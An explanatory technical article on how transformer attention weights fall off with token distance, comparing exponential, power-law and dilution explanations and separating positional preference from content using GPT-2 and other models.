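# How attention weights decay with token distance in transformers, and what the decay shows about learned position

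## Attention, position and value-output vectors

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. In many trained transformers, attention to a word weakens the further back the word is, and in some parts of some models the decline looks close to exponential. Interpreting this decline correctly requires some knowledge of what attention computes and what it moves between positions in the text.

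The most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Current models are thousands of times larger and often encode position differently, so findings about GPT-2 Small can't be assumed to apply to other models until someone repeats them there.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

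A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. These vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward network (or MLP). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and it is the only part that carries information between tokens. The feed-forward network processes each position separately.

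Each part adds its result to the vector it reads instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. A token's state at a given layer is its vector in that stream, which is the original embedding plus whatever the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns each token's state into probabilities for the next token.

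During training, the model predicts every token of a text at once, each from the tokens before it. A causal mask prevents each prediction from using the token being predicted or any later token. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so those tokens receive no attention. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The fifth token can attend to five tokens and the five-hundredth to five hundred, which matters when averaging attention over a text.

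### One head, step by step

A token at position $i$ attends to a token at position $j$, where $j \le i$. The distance between them is $d = i - j$, so the previous token is at distance 1 and the attending token itself is at distance 0. Layer normalisation rescales the tokens' states before a head reads them, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the rescaled states.

The head multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and $x_j$ by another learned matrix $W_K$ to get a key. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant vector, a bias, each time:

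$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$$

The attention score is the dot product of the two, scaled down:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key (64 in GPT-2 Small), not a distance. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance entries has variance $d_k$. They suspected that without it, keys with many entries would produce scores large enough to stall training.

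A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The attention weights for one query are all positive and sum to 1. The softmax denominator sums over every token the query can attend to, so each weight depends on all of those tokens, not just on the query and the token being weighted.

The attention weights only set how much each token contributes to the head's output. To compute that output, the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get a value, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix, $W_O$. In GPT-2 Small, each value has 64 entries, and $W_O$ expands the average back to 768, the width of the residual stream.

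Averaging first and projecting afterwards gives the same answer as doing it the other way round, because both steps are linear. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write the head's output as a plain weighted sum:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad u_j = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

The value-output vector $u_j$ of token $j$ is what the head would add to the attending token's state if it gave token $j$ all of its attention. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. Vaswani and colleagues instead described joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent.

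### Two factors from separate matrices

The weight $a_{ij}$ comes from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, while the value-output vector $u_j$ comes from $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the two pairs share no parameters. Elhage and colleagues treat them as two circuits. The query-key circuit determines where a head attends, and the output-value circuit determines what an attended token contributes. As a thought experiment, they suggest running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model built from attention alone, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in the weights.

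The value-output vector $u_j$ depends on $x_j$ but not on $i$. If a token at position 40 receives the same weight from the tokens at positions 41 and 400, it contributes the same vector to the head's output at both positions. Distance from the attending token can therefore affect a single head's output only through the attention weights, which is a good reason to study how they decay. However, the weights need to be interpreted with caution, because a token that receives very little weight can still contribute a lot to the output if its value-output vector is long enough.

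The separation holds for one head in one layer. In deeper layers, $x_j$ includes the outputs of heads in earlier layers, so value-output vectors from one layer help determine the attention scores in the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a text has three tokens, "boats leave early", and a head is updating the state of "early". The numbers in this example are invented, and the value-output vectors have two entries instead of 768.

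| Token | Distance | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value-output vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boats | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (10, 0) | (0.900, 0) |
| leave | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 1) | (0.245, 0.245) |
| early | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.665) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The score of "early" exceeds that of "leave" by 1, and its weight is $e^1 \approx 2.72$ times as large. It exceeds that of "boats" by 2, and the ratio of weights is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The denominator cancels when one weight is divided by another, so in general a difference in scores becomes a ratio of weights:

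$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{im})$$

Adding 5 to all three scores would change nothing.

Replacing "leave" with a token whose score is 3 raises the denominator to 28.47 and lowers the weight on "boats" from 0.090 to 0.035, although the score and distance of "boats" stay the same. The ratio of the weight on "early" to the weight on "boats" is still 7.39. A raw attention weight always depends partly on the other tokens in the context, so ratios are often safer to compare.

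In the original example, the head's output is the sum of the last column, (1.145, 0.910). "Boats" gets 9% of the attention but contributes the longest vector of the three.

### How position enters

The formula for the score does not use $i$ or $j$ as numbers. Two identical states would get identical scores at any position, so model designers usually supply position in some other way.

GPT-2 uses learned absolute position vectors. It stores one trained vector for each of the 1,024 positions it can handle and adds that vector to the embedding of the token at that position before the first layer. Any sensitivity to distance must therefore come from how the query-key matrices combine two absolute positions.

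In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which removes position vectors and subtracts a penalty from each attention score equal to the distance between the tokens times a constant slope. They fixed each head's slope before training, from 1/2 down to 1/256 in a model with eight heads. A linear penalty on scores makes the weights decay exponentially with distance if the tokens' content contributes equally to every score.

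Su, Lu and colleagues proposed rotary encoding (RoPE) in *RoFormer* (2021). It rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. Llama 3 and Gemma both use RoPE, and in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), Chen, Yue and colleagues describe it as a core component of modern transformers. Su and colleagues also claim that it makes the influence between tokens decay with distance, but Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024).

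The last option is to add no position information and rely on the causal mask. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that models trained this way performed nearly as well as models with learned position vectors. They conjecture that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each token, and so its approximate position.

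At 1.3 billion parameters, Haviv and colleagues' model with no position scheme reached a perplexity of 13.10 (a measure of prediction error, lower being better), against 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. They also trained small networks, called probes, to predict a token's position from its state. The probes failed at the first layer of the model without a scheme, but by the middle layers they did about as well as on the model with learned vectors. When the researchers removed position information from a model that has no causal mask, training failed, with a perplexity of 147 against about 4 with position information. This is fairly strong evidence that the causal mask supplies the position signal when there is no explicit scheme.

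How a causal transformer represents position without positional encodings is less settled. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that such a model can in principle represent both absolute and relative position. Barbero and colleagues object that the proof for absolute position relies on a very general approximation theorem, which they see as a practical limitation. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) traces the signal to the similarity between the states of nearby tokens, using experiments on small models and artificial tasks such as reversing a string of digits. On either account, when a head's attention falls with distance, a positional encoding may not be the cause.

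The schemes also differ in whether position enters the value-output vectors. ALiBi and rotary encoding act on scores, or on queries and keys, and add nothing to the values. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the residual stream, where $W_V$ acts on them along with everything else. In the first layer, the state is just the token embedding plus the position vector, so Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes the value-output vector there as a function of a token's identity and position, with no influence from its neighbours. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that when the same token appears at two places in a text, what a first-layer head takes from it differs only through the position vector. That vector encodes absolute position, so the value-output vector carries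 no information about how far away the attending token is.

### Three common patterns

A previous-token head puts most of its attention weight on the token at distance 1, whatever that token is. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content.

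Previous-token heads, induction heads and attention sinks each affect a plot of weight against distance differently. In a previous-token head, the weight drops sharply beyond a distance of one token. An induction head attends wherever the repetition lies, which may be 5 tokens back or 500. Sinks make decay hardest to measure because they absorb so much attention. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 Small on inputs of 40 tokens and found that tokens in the second half gave on average 56% of their attention to the first token, across all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12. For a typical prompt in the far larger Llama 405B, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, put the share at almost 80%. The first token lies at a different distance from every query, so averaging over many queries spreads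 the sink's weight across many distances and raises the far end of the curve.

### Habit, text or arithmetic

A head's distance profile is its average attention weight as a function of distance. The profile may fall with distance because the head's query-key matrices give lower scores to distant positions regardless of the words there. It may also fall because writers keep related words close together, so even a head that matched words purely by content would attend mostly to nearby ones.

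Average attention weight can fall with distance even when a head has no preference for nearby tokens. A head that scores all tokens equally gives each one a tenth of its attention at position 10 and a thousandth at position 1,000. Only late queries have tokens at long distances, and they give each token a smaller share, so the head's average weight declines with distance. Interpreting the decay in a trained model therefore requires knowing how much comes from the head's learned preference, how much from the text, and how much from this arithmetic effect.

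## Exponential, power-law or diluted: which curve fits

The shape of a head's distance profile is better evidence of its cause than the fact that attention falls with distance. The curve differs depending on whether scores drop steadily with distance, drop quickly and then level out, or don't depend on distance at all.

### Three curves and the scores behind them

The softmax exponentiates scores, so subtracting something from a score multiplies the weight by a factor below 1. Suppose that all tokens have the same content, and that a head subtracts $d/L$ from the score of a token at distance $d$. The weights are then proportional to

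$$\exp(-d/L)$$

This is exponential decay with decay length $L$. Each further token multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weight halves every $0.69L$ tokens, and 37% of it remains after $L$ tokens. ALiBi's slopes of 1/2 to 1/256 give decay lengths of 2 to 256 tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that a penalty of this kind introduces exponential decay into each attention map. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) notes that memories in ACT-R, a model of human cognition, fade along the same curve.

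If the head subtracts $\alpha \log d$ instead, the weights follow a power law:

$$\exp(-\alpha \log d) = d^{-\alpha}$$

Under a power law, the penalty grows more and more slowly with distance $d$, so distant tokens keep far more weight than under an exponential. One version of KERPLE, a family of position schemes from 2022, subtracts $r_1 \log(1 + r_2 d)$ from each score, which gives weights proportional to $(1 + r_2 d)^{-r_1}$. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) instead changes the weights directly, multiplying them after the softmax in a small GPT-2-style model by a power-law factor that imitates human forgetting. The weights then no longer sum to 1, but the layer normalisation that follows cancels the change in overall scale.

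A decay applied to the scores gives a different curve from the same decay applied to the weights. *Linear Recency Bias* also tests an older method that mixes a bonus of $e^{-\lambda d}$ into the scores. The bonus decays exponentially, but the weights don't, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. At long distances the bonus is close to zero, so the weights level off instead of continuing to fall.

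The last curve is that of equal attention, $1/n$ with $n$ tokens in view. Dilution, the thinning of attention as more tokens come into view, also affects heads with strong preferences. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) considers a head that favours the token a fixed number of places back. With $n$ tokens in view, the favoured token's weight is

$$a(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

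where $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens divided by that of the favoured one. Equal attention is the case $\bar r = 1$. If each of the others gets on average a hundredth of the favoured token's weight, that token receives 91% of the attention with 11 tokens in view, 50% with 101, and 9% with 1,001. Its distance from the query never changes. The formula is exact, but $\bar r$ may itself depend on $n$. Where the scores of distant tokens are roughly flat, it stays nearly constant, and curves of this form fitted the paper's experiments with an $R^2$ between 0.72 and 0.94. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for.)

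### Telling the curves apart

Taking logarithms turns two of the curves into straight lines:

$$\log a = c - \frac{d}{L} \qquad\qquad \log a = c - \alpha \log d$$

An exponential is a straight line on a log-linear plot, where the logarithm of the attention weight is plotted against distance, while a power law is a straight line on a log-log plot. The two can also be distinguished from a table of weights, because an exponential falls by a constant fraction with each additional token and a power law falls by a constant fraction each time the distance doubles.

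Distinguishing an exponential from a power law requires a wide range of distances. If a $1/d$ curve and an exponential agree at 20 and 40 tokens, they differ by only 6% at 30, which noise could easily hide. If they agree at 20 and 200 instead, the exponential is 74% higher at the midpoint. Systematic errors, such as a curve that is too low at short distances and too high at long ones, indicate a poor fit even when $R^2$ is high, because almost any smooth falling curve will have a high $R^2$ on falling data.

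Dilution depends on the query's position, so it requires a different check. For a single query, equal attention gives the same weight at every distance. For a key fixed at position $j$, a query $d$ tokens later has $d + j$ tokens in view, so equal attention gives the key a weight of $1/(d+j)$. For the first token in a text, this is close to $1/d$, a power law. For a token at position 300, the weight falls by only a quarter between distance 1 and distance 100. Dilution can therefore look like a power law near the start of a text and like no decay later on.

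### The distance profile and what distorts it

For a head $h$ and a sample of texts, the distance profile is

$$p_h(d) = \text{average of } a^{(h)}_{ij} \text{ over all pairs with } i - j = d$$

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this average for each head and subtracted it from the individual weights to see which patterns remained after removing the effect of distance. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, use a per-head measure called distance-conditioned attention mass. Summing it over the distances inside a window gives a score for how local the head is.

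Such a score describes a head only in the intact model. Ghaddar and colleagues used several scores to decide which heads of Qwen3 models needed only the most recent 1,024 tokens. When they restricted the half of Qwen3-8B's heads that looked most local by attention mass, the model's average on tests of retrieving a fact from a long text fell from 99.1 to 84.4. With three quarters of the heads restricted, the average fell to 22.6, while a selection found by searching combinations of heads kept it at 72.7. They attribute the weakness of fixed rankings to heads behaving differently once other heads have changed.

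Sinks distort the profile at its far end. Suppose that every query in a 512-token text gives half its attention to the first token. At distance 10, 502 queries contribute to the average, but only one of them is 10 tokens from the first token, so the sink adds 0.001. At distance 500, only 12 queries contribute, and the sink adds 0.042. The tail therefore rises with distance even if the head weights all other tokens equally. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this effect without changing the ratios between the remaining weights.

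Dilution also makes the profile slope downward. In the same 512-token text, a head that spreads its attention equally has an average weight of 0.0089 at distance 5, 0.0050 at distance 50 and 0.0022 at distance 400. Discarding queries that come too early in the text to have a token at the longest distance leaves the same queries for every distance, and equal attention then gives a flat profile.

Averaging over heads is harder to undo, because it can change one type of curve into another.

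### How exponential heads average into a power law

If attention in every head decays exponentially, but each head has its own rate $r = 1/L$, the fast-decaying heads contribute most of the average weight close to the query. Further out, their weights are negligible and only the slow-decaying heads contribute. The average's proportional rate of decay therefore decreases with distance, whereas a single exponential has a constant rate.

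If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, the average is an exact power law. With shape $k$ and scale $\theta$, the average of $e^{-rd}$ over all heads is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rd}\;\frac{r^{k-1} e^{-r/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\,dr$$

The two exponentials combine into $e^{-r(d + 1/\theta)}$. The standard integral $\int_0^\infty r^{k-1} e^{-rb}\,dr = \Gamma(k)/b^k$, with $b = d + 1/\theta$, then gives

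$$\frac{1}{\theta^k\,(d + 1/\theta)^k} = (1 + \theta d)^{-k}$$

At long distances this is proportional to $d^{-k}$.

Attention requires a correction because each head's weights must sum to 1. A slowly decaying head spreads its attention over more tokens, so it starts from a lower weight. For small $r$ its weights are approximately $r e^{-rd}$, and the same integral gives an average of $k\theta\,(1 + \theta d)^{-(k+1)}$. This is still a power law, but with the exponent raised by 1.

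The gamma distribution is convenient, but other broad spreads of rates come close to a power law over a limited range. ALiBi's eight slopes, each half the one before, are an example. The table below gives the weights that heads with these slopes would have in a long text if content had no effect, relative to the weight at distance 5.

| Distance | One head, slope 1/8 | Average of all eight heads | 5/d |
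|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 80 | below 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 160 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Every head in this example decays exactly exponentially, but their average is very nearly $1/d$ out to 80 tokens. So we can infer almost nothing about the curves of individual heads from a power law in a whole-model average.

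Trained heads work at different ranges, at least in one controlled setting. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small on strings of up to several hundred symbols from artificial grammars. Although the models used only learned absolute position vectors, their attention weights depended mainly on relative distance. Some heads concentrated on short distances and others on long ones, a pattern they call multi-scale. A variant whose attention depended only on relative position learned the harder grammars better than the standard model, but not as well as models with relative or rotary position schemes. They did not fit decay curves to the heads, so the experiment supports the spread of ranges that the derivation needs but does not show that the decay is exponential.

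### Head by head in GPT-2 Medium

Fitting each head separately avoids the averaging problem. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, did this for all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers of 16 heads). An analogy with insulating materials, in which one electron's influence on another decays exponentially, motivated the test. Before collecting the data, Lu predicted that an exponential would be the best fit for 65% to 85% of heads.

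The other candidates were a power law and a stretched exponential, $\exp(-(d/L)^\beta)$. With $\beta$ below 1, a stretched exponential drops steeply at first and then more gently. Lu chose between the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which scores each curve by how closely it fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

The exponential won for 2 heads out of 384. Lu first reported the power law as the winner for 71% of heads, but this turned out to be an artefact. The test documents were short, and Lu's program had filled them up to 512 positions with an end-of-text token. On average 84% of the positions were filler. Excluding them changed the ranking:

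| Curve | R² at the middle layer, with filler | R² at the middle layer, without filler | Share of heads it fits best, without filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.359 | 0.629 | 0.5% |
| Power law | 0.739 | 0.160 | 34.9% |
| Stretched exponential | 0.801 | 0.925 | 64.6% |

At the middle layer, the exponential fits better than the power law once the filler is removed. It is rarely the best fit overall because the stretched exponential includes it as the special case $\beta = 1$ and can vary $\beta$ to fit what the plain exponential misses.

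The corrected $R^2$ values come from four documents and cover distances only up to 113 tokens. Sinks are a serious problem in documents this short. In a text of 120 tokens, only seven queries have a token at distance 113, and for one of them that token is the first in the text. Lu also acknowledges that a head may fit a stretched exponential because it mixes two exponentials with different decay lengths. This could happen if the head attends over a short range for some words and a longer range for others, and the averaging problem would then occur within a single head. The result is good evidence against a pure exponential in the raw profiles of GPT-2 Medium, but much weaker evidence about the heads' positional preferences, since raw profiles mix those with content. Some heads in GPT-2 Small do look close to exponential once position is separated from content.

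Lu then measured Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the exponential share never exceeded 8%. A further comparison of Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 models showed that a trend with size in one family could reverse in another, so differences between a small model and a large one from different families may have little to do with size.

Lu also tested the exponential assumption by cutting off attention beyond three decay lengths. If attention decayed exponentially, only 5% of a head's weight would lie beyond that distance, and ignoring it should do little harm. The cutoff raised GPT-2 Medium's perplexity from 23.7 to 46.5, while keeping the same number of tokens but choosing those with the highest weights left it at 23.7. The decay lengths came from the fits with filler, and for later queries the cutoff also hides the first token, so the long tail may not explain the whole increase.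 Still, a distance cutoff clearly removes some tokens that matter for the model's predictions.

### Power laws that dilution could explain

When attention falls as a power law as a text grows, the cause may be dilution rather than a learned preference. *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention* (2025) tracks quantiles of a head's attention (the values below which given shares of the tokens fall) while a model generates text. The quantiles decline roughly as a power of the number of steps, with a median $R^2$ between 0.6 and 0.8 in several models, and the paper suggests that this may be a fundamental property of transformers. Dilution would be enough to explain the decline, because every quantile halves if a head spreads its attention in the same proportions over twice as many tokens. Dilution could also explain a result in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026),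 which reports that attention to a prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B falls on average as $1/t$ over $t$ generated tokens.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one doesn't settle how much of a decline is learned, because attention in an untrained model can decline for reasons other than dilution. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) shows that stacking causal attention layers with layer normalisation can give closer tokens higher scores than distant ones, even with no learned parameters and no order in the input. If attention declined in the same way in both models, the cause could therefore be this built-in recency bias as well as dilution. A better test would fix the query position and compare how attention varies with distance before and after training. Dilution contributes nothing to that variation, so any difference would have to come from the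 scores.

### Is "exponential-then-plateau" exponential?

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured attention weights at distances of 5 to 100 tokens in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. They used 100 Wikipedia excerpts of up to 512 tokens, with ten random seeds. In each excerpt they sampled 30 query positions and averaged the weight at each distance over all layers and heads. In all three models the average dropped steeply up to about 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off, which they describe as a universal exponential-then-plateau pattern.

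The paper's appendix lists the average weights, so the label can be checked against them. The table below shows each average divided by the same model's average at 5 tokens. The paper does not include these ratios or the calculations based on them.

| Distance | GPT-2 | 5/d | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 35 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
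| 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 65 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 95 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

GPT-2's average attention weight at distance $d$ follows $5/d$ closely up to about 50 tokens. An exponential would lose the same fraction per token at every distance, but GPT-2's average loses 13.6% per token between distances 5 and 10, 6.6% between 10 and 20, 3.5% between 20 and 35, and 2.2% between 35 and 50. If the initial rate had continued, 0.14% of the distance-5 weight would remain at 50 tokens, whereas 10% actually remains.

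The label allows for a plateau, so a fairer test subtracts one first. With a plateau of 0.0015, about GPT-2's lowest average in the table, the remaining attention weight falls by 56% between 5 and 10 tokens, by 36% per five tokens between 10 and 20, and by 27% per five tokens between 20 and 35. That is closer to an exponential, but the percentage lost per five tokens still halves. A power law with an exponent near 1 describes GPT-2 better over this range and needs no plateau.

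Attention weights decay more slowly in LLaMA and OPT than in GPT-2. Between 5 and 50 tokens, the overall exponents are 0.84 for LLaMA, 0.67 for OPT and 0.98 for GPT-2. LLaMA's points are the most uneven. Dangal and Shakya link the slower decay to depth, because GPT-2 has 12 layers, LLaMA 16 and OPT 24. But the models also differ in size, training data and position scheme, so comparing these three can't show that depth is the cause.

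None of the simple curves fits beyond 65 tokens. The averages flatten, then rise between 80 and 95 tokens in all three models. At exactly 100 tokens they jump, and in LLaMA they reach 3.7 times the weight at distance 5. Dangal and Shakya attribute the jump to the first token, which their sampling reached at that distance, and exclude it from the analysis. The smaller rise before it is unexplained. Other tokens near the start of the text may also attract attention, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

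They also warn that some of the decline comes from dilution, but this effect is probably small. Dilution would be largest if the texts were 512 tokens long and every query were included at each distance where it had a token that far back. Even then, with equal attention, the average weight at 50 tokens would be 56% of the weight at 5 tokens, compared with 10% in GPT-2. If every sampled query had at least 100 tokens before it, as the isolated jump at 100 suggests, each query contributed to all the distances and dilution did not affect the curve's shape.

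The paper's interpretation of the plateau contains a related error. At 80 tokens the average weights are between 0.0011 and 0.0021, which the paper compares with 1/80, or 0.0125, as the weight under uniform attention. But a query with a token 80 places back can have anywhere from 81 to 512 tokens in view, and for the latest queries an equal share is only 0.002. The plateau is therefore much closer to an even spread of the leftover attention than the comparison implies.

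So the $1/d$ in GPT-2's average is unlikely to come from dilution, even though it resembles the dilution curve for an early key. It may come from heads with many different decay lengths, as in the ALiBi example, or from text in which related words cluster together. A whole-model average isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and Dangal and Shakya note that it hides differences between heads.

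### A law of gravity for attention

Zhang (2026), in *Attention's Gravitational Field*, argues that a power law is the natural form for attention to take. The argument is largely by analogy. Zhang reasons that speakers prefer short constructions and resort to longer ones only when they must, compares this with learning curves and the growth of reliability in engineering, which often follow power laws, and arrives at a formula modelled on Newtonian gravity:

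$$F(d) = \frac{G}{(1 + d/r)^k}$$

The model learns $G$ and $r$ for each head.

Zhang multiplies the attention score by $F(d)$ before the softmax, so the attention weights don't follow a power law. Suppose a token that would score 3 nearby competes with a token that scores 0. Nearby, the first token's weight is about 20 times the second's. At a distance where $F$ has fallen to 0.1, the first token's score is 0.3 and its weight is about 1.35 times the second's. Further out the ratio approaches 1, so the curve has a floor. A token with a score of −3 gains weight as it recedes. Zhang regards the scheme as fundamentally aligned with KERPLE's logarithmic version, but KERPLE subtracts its term from the score, and only subtraction produces a power law in the weights.

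The experiments don't favour one curve over another either. Zhang trained three-layer English-German translation models for about 15 hours each on one GPU. Validation accuracy was 70.45% with the gravity formula, 70.48% with a learnable version of ALiBi, and 70.59% with standard position vectors. Applying the distance factor to the values as well as the scores raised accuracy to 70.76% for both the best gravity variant and a multiplicative ALiBi variant. Zhang doesn't report how much accuracy varied between runs, and differences of a few hundredths of a point are probably noise.

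Zhang offers a sensible reason why the choice of curve makes so little difference. Exponentials and power laws nearly coincide at short distances, where most of the attention goes, and separate only in the tail. Zhang reports that in KERPLE's much larger comparison, the power-law version performed only slightly better than the exponential one. Good performance from a model with either curve built in is therefore poor evidence about which curve an unconstrained model would learn.

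### What happens as the text gets longer

The tail has a larger effect on how attention to nearby tokens changes over the course of a text. If a head's weights decay exponentially with a decay length of 20, the five most recent tokens, including the query itself, receive 22% of its attention with 512 tokens in view and still 22% with 8,192, because the extra tokens receive almost none. If the weights are proportional to $1/(d+1)$, this share drops from 33% to 24%. If the weights are equal, it drops from 1% to 0.06%.

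Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, measured this five-token share in language models of up to 8 billion parameters that use rotary encoding. They averaged it over all heads and layers, for eight documents of 8,192 tokens each. Tokens attended mostly to themselves and their neighbours, but less so at later positions, an effect the researchers call locality decay. This decay was stronger in decoder-only models, the design of GPT-2 and most current language models, than in models that read the input with a separate encoder.

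In locality decay, the distance profile becomes flatter as the query's position in the text increases. A single exponential with a short decay length would not produce this, but a heavy-tailed curve would, as would a mixture in which some heads spread their attention so widely that it becomes diluted. However, the decoder-only models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so three quarters of the positions lay beyond the training length, and the probability the models gave to the correct next token dropped sharply somewhere in that range. Dilution is the likelier cause if the five-token share already falls within the first 2,048 positions. If it falls only after them, the models may be failing to handle unfamiliar positions.

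## The positional kernel: separating position from content

A head's positional kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same content. The kernel isolates the head's preference for positions, while the raw distance profile also includes the effects of content.

Gibson computes kernels for the first layer of GPT-2 Small from the model's weights, without running the model on text. If such a kernel falls with distance, clustering of related words can't be the cause, because the calculation includes only the query's word. Dilution can't be the cause either, because each kernel describes a single query.

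### Two factors in every weight

Suppose that the key of the token at position $j$ is the sum of a position part $P_j$, which is the same whatever the token, and a content part $E_j$, which is the same wherever the token lies:

$$k_j = P_j + E_j$$

The attention score is a dot product, so it splits into two terms, and exponentiating a sum gives a product:

$$\exp(s_{ij}) = \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot P_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot E_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

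The exponential that contains $E_j$ is the content factor, $c_{ij}$. The positional kernel is the softmax of the position scores on their own:

$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot P_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot P_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the attention formula by the kernel's normalising sum gives

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \kappa_{im}\, c_{im}}$$

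The denominator is now the kernel-weighted average of the content factors of the tokens in view. A token gets more attention than its kernel weight if its content factor is above this average, and less if it is below. When all the content factors are equal, they cancel, and each token's attention equals its kernel weight.

For example, suppose three tokens, ordered from the most distant to the query token, have kernel weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If their content factors are 6, 1 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 2. The attention weights are then 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. The most distant token has the largest attention weight, although its kernel weight is the smallest.

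If the kernel is exponential with decay length $L$, a token whose content factor is $c$ times as large can be $L \ln c$ tokens farther away and get the same weight. In a head with a decay length of 50, doubling the content factor offsets about 35 tokens of distance. In a head with a decay length of 2, it offsets 1.4 tokens, and a token 20 places back needs a content factor about 22,000 times that of the token at the query position to get the same weight.

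The kernel still depends on the query, because $q_i$ multiplies the position part. A head could attend more to nearby positions when the current token is "the" and more to distant ones when it is a closing bracket. Gibson found that the first-layer kernels of GPT-2 Small depend only weakly on the query token, so we can reasonably describe a head's kernel without specifying that token.

### What layer normalisation does to the split

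In the first layer, a token's state is its embedding $e_j$ plus the position vector $p_j$, which looks like an exact split already. Layer normalisation spoils it. Once the learned scale and offset are absorbed into the neighbouring matrices and the vectors are centred, the head reads

$$\sqrt{D}\;\frac{e_j + p_j}{|e_j + p_j|}$$

where $D = 768$ is the width of the residual stream. The length in the denominator depends on both the token and the position. A token with a long embedding shrinks the position's share of the key, and a token with a short one enlarges it.

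In GPT-2 Small, this length varies by about 20% either way between tokens at the same position. If that position adds 5 to the score of a token of average length, it adds 4.2 for a token whose length is 20% above average and 6.25 for one whose length is 20% below. Exponentiation turns this gap into an eightfold difference in weight, which no function of position alone can reproduce.

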